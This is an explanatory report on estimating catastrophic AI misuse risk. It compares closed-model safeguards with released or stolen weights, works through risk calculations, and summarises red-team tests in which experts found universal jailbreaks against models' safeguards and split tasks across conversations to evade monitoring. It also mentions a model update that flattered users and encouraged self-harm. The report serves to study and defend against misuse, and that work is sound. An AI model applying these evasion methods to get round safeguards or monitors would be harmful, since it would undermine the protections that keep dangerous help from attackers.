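# Closed-model safeguards and uncontrolled weights in estimates of AI misuse risk

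## What a developer controls before and after the weights leave

Misuse of an AI model is deliberate use of it to cause harm, from writing scam messages to preparing an attack. Misuse is catastrophic when it kills very many people or disables systems on which a whole society depends, such as its electricity supply. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers try to estimate how large this risk is. Their estimates depend heavily on who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can refuse requests, monitor how people use the model and close accounts, but it can't use these controls on someone who has a copy of the weights.

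How much of the estimated risk of catastrophic misuse comes from models that a developer still controls, and how much from weights outside its control? Does the open release or theft of the weights determine how large the risk becomes?

### Weights and access

A language model produces text by running its input through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. Training, the process of finding good values for them, costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed. The finished weights, however, are only files. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one portable hard drive.

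The developer of a closed model keeps its weights. Other people use the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The user's text goes to computers the developer controls, where the model runs, and only the answer comes back. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 and explains on its help page that users can run them on their own machines and fine-tune them, which means training them further on examples the users choose. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", because most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code.

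Anyone who has a model's weights still needs hardware to run them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, though much smaller models run on a personal computer. People without the hardware can rent it or buy access from a hosting provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines. Some use of open-weight models therefore still passes through an intermediary who could monitor it, but users choose the intermediary and can do without one.

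### The path of a request to a closed model

Developers of closed models limit misuse with several safeguards, and a request meets them roughly in the following order.

Before accepting any request, a developer can ask customers to identify themselves, and it can reserve the most dangerous abilities for customers it has vetted. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. The general public gets Fable, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted people and organisations can get Mythos, which relaxes some of those safeguards.

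The text of the request then goes to an input classifier, a separate AI system that looks for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the previous pair of models, when a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic set them cautiously, so most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model, including harmless ones. Even so, the classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

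A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which may decline it. In refusal training, developers use demonstrations and human ratings to teach the model to turn down harmful requests. People get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out answers the model would normally refuse to give. If the model answers, an output classifier can check the text before the user sees it.

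Monitoring can detect misuse that a check on a single message would miss. An attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and put each one in a separate conversation. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. When monitoring detects suspected misuse, the developer can slow or ban the account. Solaiman and colleagues count this ability to block users at any time among the main safety benefits of a remote interface.

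The developer can also change the model for everyone at once. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

As a last resort, a developer can easily withdraw a closed model and restore it later. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, which it considered narrow and no cause for a recall. The government later relaxed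 the controls, and Fable 5 was available again by 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Testing is needed to show how well these safeguards stand up to a determined attacker. Nearly all of them run on machines that the developer controls.

### What remains once the weights are outside

A copy of a model's weights does not include the safeguards that the developer ran around the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own leading models. Elsewhere in the framework, they add that a developer can also build protection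 into the weights by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Filtering is harder to undo than refusal training, although a user can still paste the missing information into a prompt.

Developers sometimes publish a classifier with the weights. Casper and colleagues consider such tools valuable, but anyone who runs the model can easily turn them off. They help companies that want a safe product but do little to stop someone who wants an unsafe one. Refusal training is harder to remove because that requires changing the weights, but further training can do it.

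| Control | Closed model | Open weights at a hosting provider | Weights on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | The developer decides | The provider decides; the user can go elsewhere | None |
| Input and output classifiers | The developer runs them | The provider may run them | The user can leave them out |
| Refusal training and data filtering | In the weights | In the weights, unless the provider serves an altered version | In the weights, until someone alters them |
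| Monitoring | Covers all traffic | Covers the provider's own customers | None |
| Later fixes | Reach every user | Need the provider's cooperation | Need the user's cooperation |
| Withdrawal | Possible | The provider can stop, but copies remain | Impossible |

The last row shows the biggest difference between the two kinds of model. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and a reversal like GPT-4o's was not possible for it. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card, the document it published with the weights, that attackers could retrain the models for harm and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as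 a significant barrier to casual misusers. A motivated person can still find a copy that someone else saved.

A developer can stop offering a closed model if it changes its mind, but it cannot recall released weights. Before releasing weights, it therefore has to consider how the model could be misused for as long as copies exist, including through modification methods that nobody has invented yet.

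*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open weights, following earlier work by Kapoor and others. Two are losses of control, since the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. The other three (broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run and adapt a model locally) are also the reasons people want open weights. Running a model locally lets hospitals keep patient data on their own premises and researchers study the model's internals, but it also lets attackers work unobserved. The argument over release is therefore about how much risk and benefit it brings, and many estimates concern marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what attackers could already do.

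### Release, theft and leak

Weights can leave a developer's control in three ways, which differ in how many people get the weights and how well anyone has prepared.

A developer that deliberately releases a model's weights to the public can first filter the training data, test what the model does after hostile fine-tuning, and withhold the weights if the results are bad. Once released, the weights are available to everyone at once. Tse and colleagues sort the recipients into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose means are comparable to those of an AI developer. They argue that what passes between the groups matters more than any group alone. An ordinary user cannot retrain a large model, but a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download.

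If one group steals a model's weights and keeps them to itself, very few people have access to them, but those people may be capable. Bengio and colleagues describe possible thieves as ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states, and they found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A thief would probably get a better model than any available for download, since closed models are more capable on average. The stolen model might also have fewer protections. Anthropic's system card mentions that "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards, exist during training, and someone who stole such a version would have no refusal training to remove. The danger then depends on what the group wants. It may well prefer not to share the model, which is more useful to a state or a criminal gang while rivals lack it.

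A public leak spreads weights as widely as a deliberate release, but no one will have filtered the training data with public weights in mind, and defenders will have had no warning. The leak can come from a thief who publishes the files, or from an employee or partner who had legitimate access. Bengio and colleagues write that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, potentially without any of the mitigations. That comparison fits a public leak better than a private theft, in which most would-be attackers never get the weights, so an estimate that treats all stolen weights alike will get one of these cases wrong.

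### Access in stages

Several arrangements fall between a closed model and a free download. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the interface, which changes the weights but keeps them in the developer's hands. Researchers have used such services to undo a hosted model's safeguards. Other developers restrict a powerful model to selected customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners as well, according to the broadcaster DW.

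Staged release applies the same idea to a model whose weights the developer means to publish eventually. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) recalls, and released it later that year. With GLM-5.3, from August 2026, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access through an interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Murati's company, Thinking Machines, also publishes weights and favours staged releases, which its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents as a way to give defenders time to prepare. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that a developer should not release a model at all if it cannot do so safely.

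A developer that releases a model in stages can stop the release, or change its plans based on what it learns from early users, until it publishes the weights. After that it can do neither, however many stages came before.

### Why cyberattack and biological weapons dominate the estimates

Estimates of catastrophic misuse concentrate on two fields where a small group could do disproportionate damage and a lack of skill holds back many would-be attackers. A model can supply skill they lack. Uplift is the usual term for how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

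Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its strongest models excelled at finding and exploiting software flaws and could carry out other parts of a cyberattack. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Developers and researchers also worry about other risks, such as large-scale manipulation of opinion, but the path from a model's answer to mass harm is harder to trace in those cases.

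Both fields are also dual-use, so a defender and an attacker can ask the same question. Finding the flaws in a piece of software, for example, is routine work for the engineer who maintains it. The wording of a request often doesn't show which of the two sent it, so developers of closed models rely on knowing who is asking. They lose this knowledge, among other things, when the weights leave.

Before releasing the weights, a developer may find it easier to limit a model's knowledge of dangerous biology than its hacking skills. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, although one attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. They leave open whether filtering would work for hacking, because the skills needed for attack and defence overlap so closely. A developer who wants to release a good programming model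 may be unable to leave out the hacking skills.

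## How an estimate divides the risk

Estimates of misuse risk usually multiply a few factors together. For catastrophic misuse, a simple version is:

expected events per year = would-be attackers × share who get usable help × chance of success with that help

Would-be attackers are the people or groups who would attempt a catastrophic attack in a given year. Usable help means answers from a model good enough to move the attack forward. The result is the expected number of events per year, so 0.05 means one event every 20 years on average. Multiplying it by the harm per event gives the expected harm, in deaths or dollars. When attackers can choose among several models, an analyst calculates the figure for each model and adds the results, counting each attacker only under the model they use.

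A closed model's safeguards reduce the share of attackers who get usable help. For uncontrolled weights, the reduction from safeguards is close to zero, although some attackers may still fail to find the weights or lack the hardware to run them.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people would attempt an attack each year, that none of them could succeed without a model's help, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success with it. If a closed model's safeguards keep 95% of them from getting help, the other 50 get it, and the expected number of successful attacks is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year. If the weights are open all year, all 1,000 get help and the expected number is 1.0.

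If the developer keeps the model closed for six months and then publishes the weights, the closed half of the year contributes 0.025 events and the open half contributes 0.5, for a total of 0.525. About 95% of the year's risk comes from the open half.

Theft adds a probability to the calculation, such as a 10% chance that someone steals the weights at the start of the year. If the thief posts them publicly, all 1,000 attackers get help instead of 50, so this risk adds 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.1 expected events. If the thief is a single capable group that keeps the weights and has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack, the risk adds 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 expected events.

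The results change a good deal if the safeguards stop only half of the attackers:

| Expected events in the year | Safeguards stop 95% | Safeguards stop 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed all year | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Open all year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Closed for six months, then open | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| Share of that total from the open half | 95% | 67% |
| Added by a 10% chance of a public leak | 0.095 | 0.05 |
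| Added by a 10% chance of private theft | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Opening the weights doubles the yearly risk if the closed model's safeguards are weak and multiplies it by 20 if they are strong. Better safeguards therefore make a closed model safer, but they also raise the share of the remaining risk that comes from release or theft.

By the same arithmetic, the open period contributes more expected events than the closed one once it lasts longer than the closed period multiplied by the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. After six closed months, that takes about nine days if 5% get past and three months if 50% do. Delay still reduces the total. With safeguards that 5% of attackers get past, each extra month that the model stays closed reduces the expected events for that month from about 0.083 to 0.004.

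Attackers may be held back by something other than AI, such as difficulty obtaining the materials for a weapon. If a model's help gives them only a 0.001% chance of success for that reason, an open model would lead to 0.01 expected events a year and a closed one to 0.0005. Release would still multiply the risk by 20, but it would add less than one expected event per century. Attackers may also be competent already. If their chance of success is 0.09% without a model and 0.1% with one, the expected number of events a year is 0.905 with the closed model and 1.0 with the open one, and nearly all of the risk would exist without AI.

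The example also treats all attackers as equally able, which they aren't. The 50 who get past the safeguards may well be the most skilled. If each of them has a 1% chance of success and each of the other 950 has a 0.05% chance, the closed model leads to 0.5 expected events and the open one to 0.975. Release then roughly doubles the risk, even though the safeguards still stop 95% of attackers. An estimate based only on the percentage of attackers stopped would leave out these differences in skill.

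### Published versions of the calculation

Researchers have built more detailed versions of this equation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes starting with attackers who use little or no AI and estimating their number, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. Experts then judge how a model with given test scores would change each factor, and a computer samples repeatedly from their ranges to produce a spread of totals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives tentative results for nine scenarios. AI raised the estimated risk in seven, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The number of attackers can also change, because an open release may draw in people who would not otherwise have tried. The worked example leaves this out.

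Safeguards rarely divide attackers neatly into those who get help and those who don't. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat safeguards as a cost in time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit, and theirs concerns a hypothetical closed assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They calculate the risk as

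R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The developer works this out for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference between the two results is the risk the assistant adds.

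The developer measures the delay that safeguards cause by paying testers to get a set of harmful requests answered and recording how long they take. Suppose an attacker would need four weeks with an unrestricted model, and evading the safeguards takes another eight. The attacker then has the same chance of success after twelve weeks as they would have had after four with an unrestricted model. An attacker willing to spend only six weeks would quit well before that point. How much the safeguards achieve therefore depends partly on how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

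Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards, in which someone finds a jailbreak that works on every request. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers needed time to use the new help. A developer that could fix or restrict the assistant within one month would therefore act in time. Clymer and colleagues did not model open weights, but the same reasoning suggests that risk would also climb gradually after a release, though no developer could cut off access in the meantime. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false.

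*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), is the most direct attempt to quantify how the way a model is released affects risk. For ten kinds of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm by an exposure factor that depends on how people access the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through an interface, 2 for open weights, about 0.5 for access with extra safety filters, and between 0.001 and 0.09 for access limited to vetted customers. The factor for vetted access is highest for state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers or work through front companies, so the calculation allows for the most capable attackers being the hardest to keep out.

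For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, they arrive at these totals for additional cybercrime damage per year:

| How people reach the model | Added damage per year | Open weights compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | – |
| Public interface | $67.9 billion | 2 times as much |
| Interface with extra safety filters | $39.3 billion | 3.5 times as much |
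| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | More than 400 times as much |

Opening the weights either doubles the estimated damage or multiplies it several hundredfold, depending on which closed arrangement it replaces. But these figures are weak evidence. Anterola and colleagues describe the exposure factors as their own uncited assumptions, and every total scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They also used two methods to estimate the chance that an attacker completes a full network intrusion, got 0.6 and 0.084, and did not resolve the sevenfold difference.

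The totals are also of little use for judging the risk of catastrophes. About 73% of the damage from public access comes from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and low-skill malware. Attacks on critical infrastructure and national-scale intrusions, the two categories closest to catastrophic misuse, contribute about $10 million of the $67.9 billion. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate a total.

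### Marginal risk

Knowing that people could misuse an open model does not reveal how much risk its release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step framework for working that out. "Foundation models" are large models that people adapt to many uses. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and does the following:

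1. Identify the threat: who would attack, with what resources, and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

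In terms of the equation, the second and third steps establish how many attacks would succeed anyway, the fourth gives the increase, and the fifth covers how long it would last.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two cases, one of which was the use of AI to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input until it fails. Defenders used the same tools, protected their systems in layers and paid outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. They also doubted that a closed model's developer could reliably tell an attacker's search from a defender's. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

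In the other case, sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk, so the framework does not automatically favour release. Photo editing had long made such imagery possible, but anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no editing skill could then use it. The models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, and the defences looked poor.

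Their conclusion about software flaws is nearly three years old and rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic's 2026 reports of models that excel at finding and exploiting flaws are a reason to redo the analysis, though the framework doesn't depend on that conclusion.

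Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, though that did not make them wrong. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives available to an attacker. Estimates also often leave the attacker undefined, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues. Two estimates can therefore differ simply because one analyst imagined a lone novice and the other a funded team.

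The framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against the benefits, and it can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. Its creators acknowledge both limits. The second matters more for open weights, because their release is permanent.

### The US government's use of the framework

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used marginal risk to decide whether the government should restrict open weights, in a study required by an executive order. The study's *Background* chapter defines a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines or smaller models, and added by future releases to the risk from open models already in circulation.

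NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether open models brought more marginal risk than benefit. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", but that it monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later. Intervention would be worth considering once marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called this a relatively high standard in *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models*.

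Timing makes that standard harder to meet. NTIA observed that most research covers models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release, when the government could restrict only later models. NTIA's chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* notes that open models are likely to match closed models' abilities within months or years. NTIA therefore suggested watching closed models for early warning, which would let the government act before anyone has an open equivalent.

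### The choice of baseline

Every marginal estimate compares a release with something else, known as the baseline. In the worked example, an open model leads to 1.0 expected events a year. How much of this the release adds depends on the comparison:

| Baseline | Expected events under the baseline | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0 | 1.0 |
| The same model kept closed, with safeguards that stop 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
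| The same model kept closed, with safeguards that stop 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An open model that gives a 0.08% chance of success | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| An equally capable open model | 1.0 | 0 |

The model and the attackers are the same in every row. Someone who wants to know how dangerous AI has become should compare the current risk with the risk if there were no AI. A developer deciding between a closed and an open release should compare the open release with its own closed model, and also account for the open models attackers already have. People who argue about "the marginal risk" of a release without naming the baseline can accept the same facts and still disagree completely.

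*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines what happens when developers start comparing each new model with the riskiest model already available instead of with a world before modern AI. Each new model can then look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose a rule allows any open release that raises the yearly risk by no more than 10% over the best open model so far. Ten releases that each use the full allowance multiply the risk by 2.6, and twenty multiply it by 6.7, though none of them breaks the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to slowly boiling a frog. It adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve, in which case the small increments need not accumulate.

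A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, prevents this drift. But it does not show that withholding a model may achieve nothing if attackers can already download an equal one. An estimate can avoid both problems by giving both the total risk and the increase from the latest release. NTIA similarly warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

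### If another developer would release anyway

Developers and governments sometimes argue that holding back a model's weights is pointless because someone else will soon publish a similar model. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter contains a version of this argument, that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries able to build such models don't restrict open weights.

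In the worked example, suppose a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months. Releasing now starts the open period three months earlier and adds about 0.24 expected events. If the rival is only a week behind, releasing now adds 0.02. The argument is therefore sound, but its strength depends on how soon and how certainly the rival will publish. If the rival has only a 50% chance of publishing at all that year, releasing now adds about 0.59 events, more than half of what it would add with no rival.

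The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers have equal models, and each is convinced that the other is about to publish. Each calculates that its own release would add almost no risk, so both publish. Expected events rise from 0.05 to 1.0 a year, but neither developer's estimate includes the increase. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, objects that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks, and that treating "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse makes this harder. The objection is about responsibility, so it doesn't show that the calculation of a single developer's effect is wrong, but it does show that adding up such calculations can miss most of the risk.

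*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the case of a worker who develops cancer after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could claim to have made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

Williams and colleagues studied a related practice, in which AI companies' safety policies refer to risk relative to competitors' models. In October 2025, the policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, did so in some form. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed them to relax safeguards if a competitor offered a similarly capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's policy required it to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

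Relaxing safeguards in this way leaves misuse risk unchanged only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Switching from a closed model to an open one may take hardware and skill that some attackers lack. Suppose that only 600 of the 1,000 attackers can find and run an open model, while the other 400 rely on an equally capable closed one. If the closed model's safeguards stop 95% of those 400, the expected number of events is 0.62. If its developer drops the safeguards because an open equivalent exists, the number rises to 1.0. An open release can therefore also increase the risk from closed models if their developers respond by relaxing safeguards.

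The argument also applies to theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is no more capable than one anyone can download. The security of a developer's weights therefore matters most while its model is well ahead of every open one. Under its September 2025 policy, which Williams and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind may adjust its security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

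### When release or theft decides the total

An uncontrolled copy of the weights adds roughly this many events:

events added = attackers newly helped × increase in their chance of success × years for which the copy makes a difference

For theft, the result also has to be multiplied by the probability that the theft happens. Release or a public leak decides how large the risk becomes when this product is much bigger than the risk from the closed model and from attackers who don't need AI. That requires all of the following:

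1. **The closed model's safeguards work on the attackers who matter.** If the most capable attackers get past them anyway, much of the risk is already present before the weights leave.
2. **The model's help makes a large difference.** Attackers who already have the skill gain little from it, and attackers who lack materials or money may fail even with it.
3. **Many attackers can obtain and run the copy.** Hosting providers and smaller versions of a model increase their number, while high hardware costs reduce it.
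4. **The advantage lasts.** The copy makes less difference once another open model matches it or defenders have adapted. It needs to last longer when the closed model's safeguards are weak, because more of the harm then occurs before release.

Even when all four conditions hold, the total risk may be small, as it was when attackers with an open model had only a 0.001% chance of success. The conditions establish where most of the risk comes from, but its size depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

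A private theft differs from a public leak because it helps only the thief. In the example with strong safeguards, a 10% chance of theft matches the closed model's 0.05 expected events only if the thief has a 50% chance of carrying out an attack. But a thief with a 10% chance of carrying out an attack that would kill ten times as many people adds as much expected harm as a public leak. Estimating the risk from theft therefore requires judging who would steal the weights and what they would do with them, as well as how likely the theft is to succeed.

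## Red-team tests of closed-model safeguards

In the worked example, a closed model's safeguards stop either 95% or 50% of attackers. The main evidence about the real share comes from red-team tests, in which skilled people try to defeat a model's safeguards and report what they find to its developer. These tests measure the effort needed to get harmful answers, so an analyst still has to judge how many attackers would give up before succeeding.

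### How the tests work

A test usually begins with a list of harmful requests in one field, such as questions that someone making a chemical weapon would need answered. The testers, or red team, look for jailbreaks that make the model answer. Graders then compare the answers with those of a model without safeguards, since a vague or wrong answer is of little use to an attacker.

The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines as an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. Someone who has one can work through a long project without needing a new jailbreak for each question. The institute, a government body, found that such attacks drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study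 by Anthropic staff, used a more exact standard. A jailbreak had to get the model to answer all eight questions on a list with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

Testers also differ in how much help they get. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models with some safeguards removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some enforcement during the tests. A real attacker has none of this help and risks losing the account. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately. The developer would tell testers when it would have banned them, then add the time a second team needed to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

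### Effort over time

By the end of 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but finding one had become harder. It compared the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using an attack that was already public. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack, and the institute expected that a novice would need far longer.

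The strength of safeguards varied by type of request and by developer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies called time a rough measure, but gaps this large probably reflect real differences in protection.

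In a public competition, more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Davies attributes the gains in resistance mainly to developers' investment in particular defences. An analyst therefore can't assume that the next model will be safer, or that a test result for biological misuse also holds for hacking.

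OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had more elaborate safeguards against use for hacking. One model checked whether a conversation concerned cybersecurity, and a second checked whether the answer was too dangerous to show. According to OpenAI, the institute still developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks using software tools.

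OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final ones because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. In OpenAI's other outside tests, the final version blocked every confirmed high-severity cyber jailbreak that the testers had found. This is good evidence that OpenAI stopped those attacks, but weaker evidence about how long it would take to find a new one.

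### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of a classifier system designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest version checked requests and answers separately, while the later ones judged each answer together with its request. The newest version screens all traffic by checking the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier.

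Paid testers attacked each version. In the results below, a serious flaw is a jailbreak that got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Flaws that opened all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Joint check of request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
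| Joint check in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Two stages, with the internal check | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Red-teamers attacked the newest version for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find. This result doesn't show that the newest version is stronger than the previous one, because at the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce only 1.7 serious flaws on average. The finding of no universal jailbreak also depends on a strict definition of "universal". A jailbreak that gets answers to six of eight questions doesn't meet that definition but could still help an attacker a great deal.

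Paid testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the first two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore better evidence that safeguards can resist ordinary attackers than that they can resist the most skilled ones.

A successful jailbreak may still make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. It normally scored 74.2%, but scored 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of jailbreak. The large difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

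### The safeguards of Claude Fable 5

For its June 2026 tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their own safeguards. An outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks with single requests, and none worked.

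Anthropic also ran two bounties with the security company Gray Swan. In the public one, participants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and found two jailbreaks for individual tasks but no universal one. The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself and drew only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, so a real attacker might do better.

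Experts with more freedom made more progress. Within a few hours, the UK institute had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. The institute was still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model, and it warned against comparing these times with those from its other tests. Another team, Trajectory Labs, took five days to adapt a jailbreak that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, again on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand top experts for several days, a modest claim compared with the bounty results.

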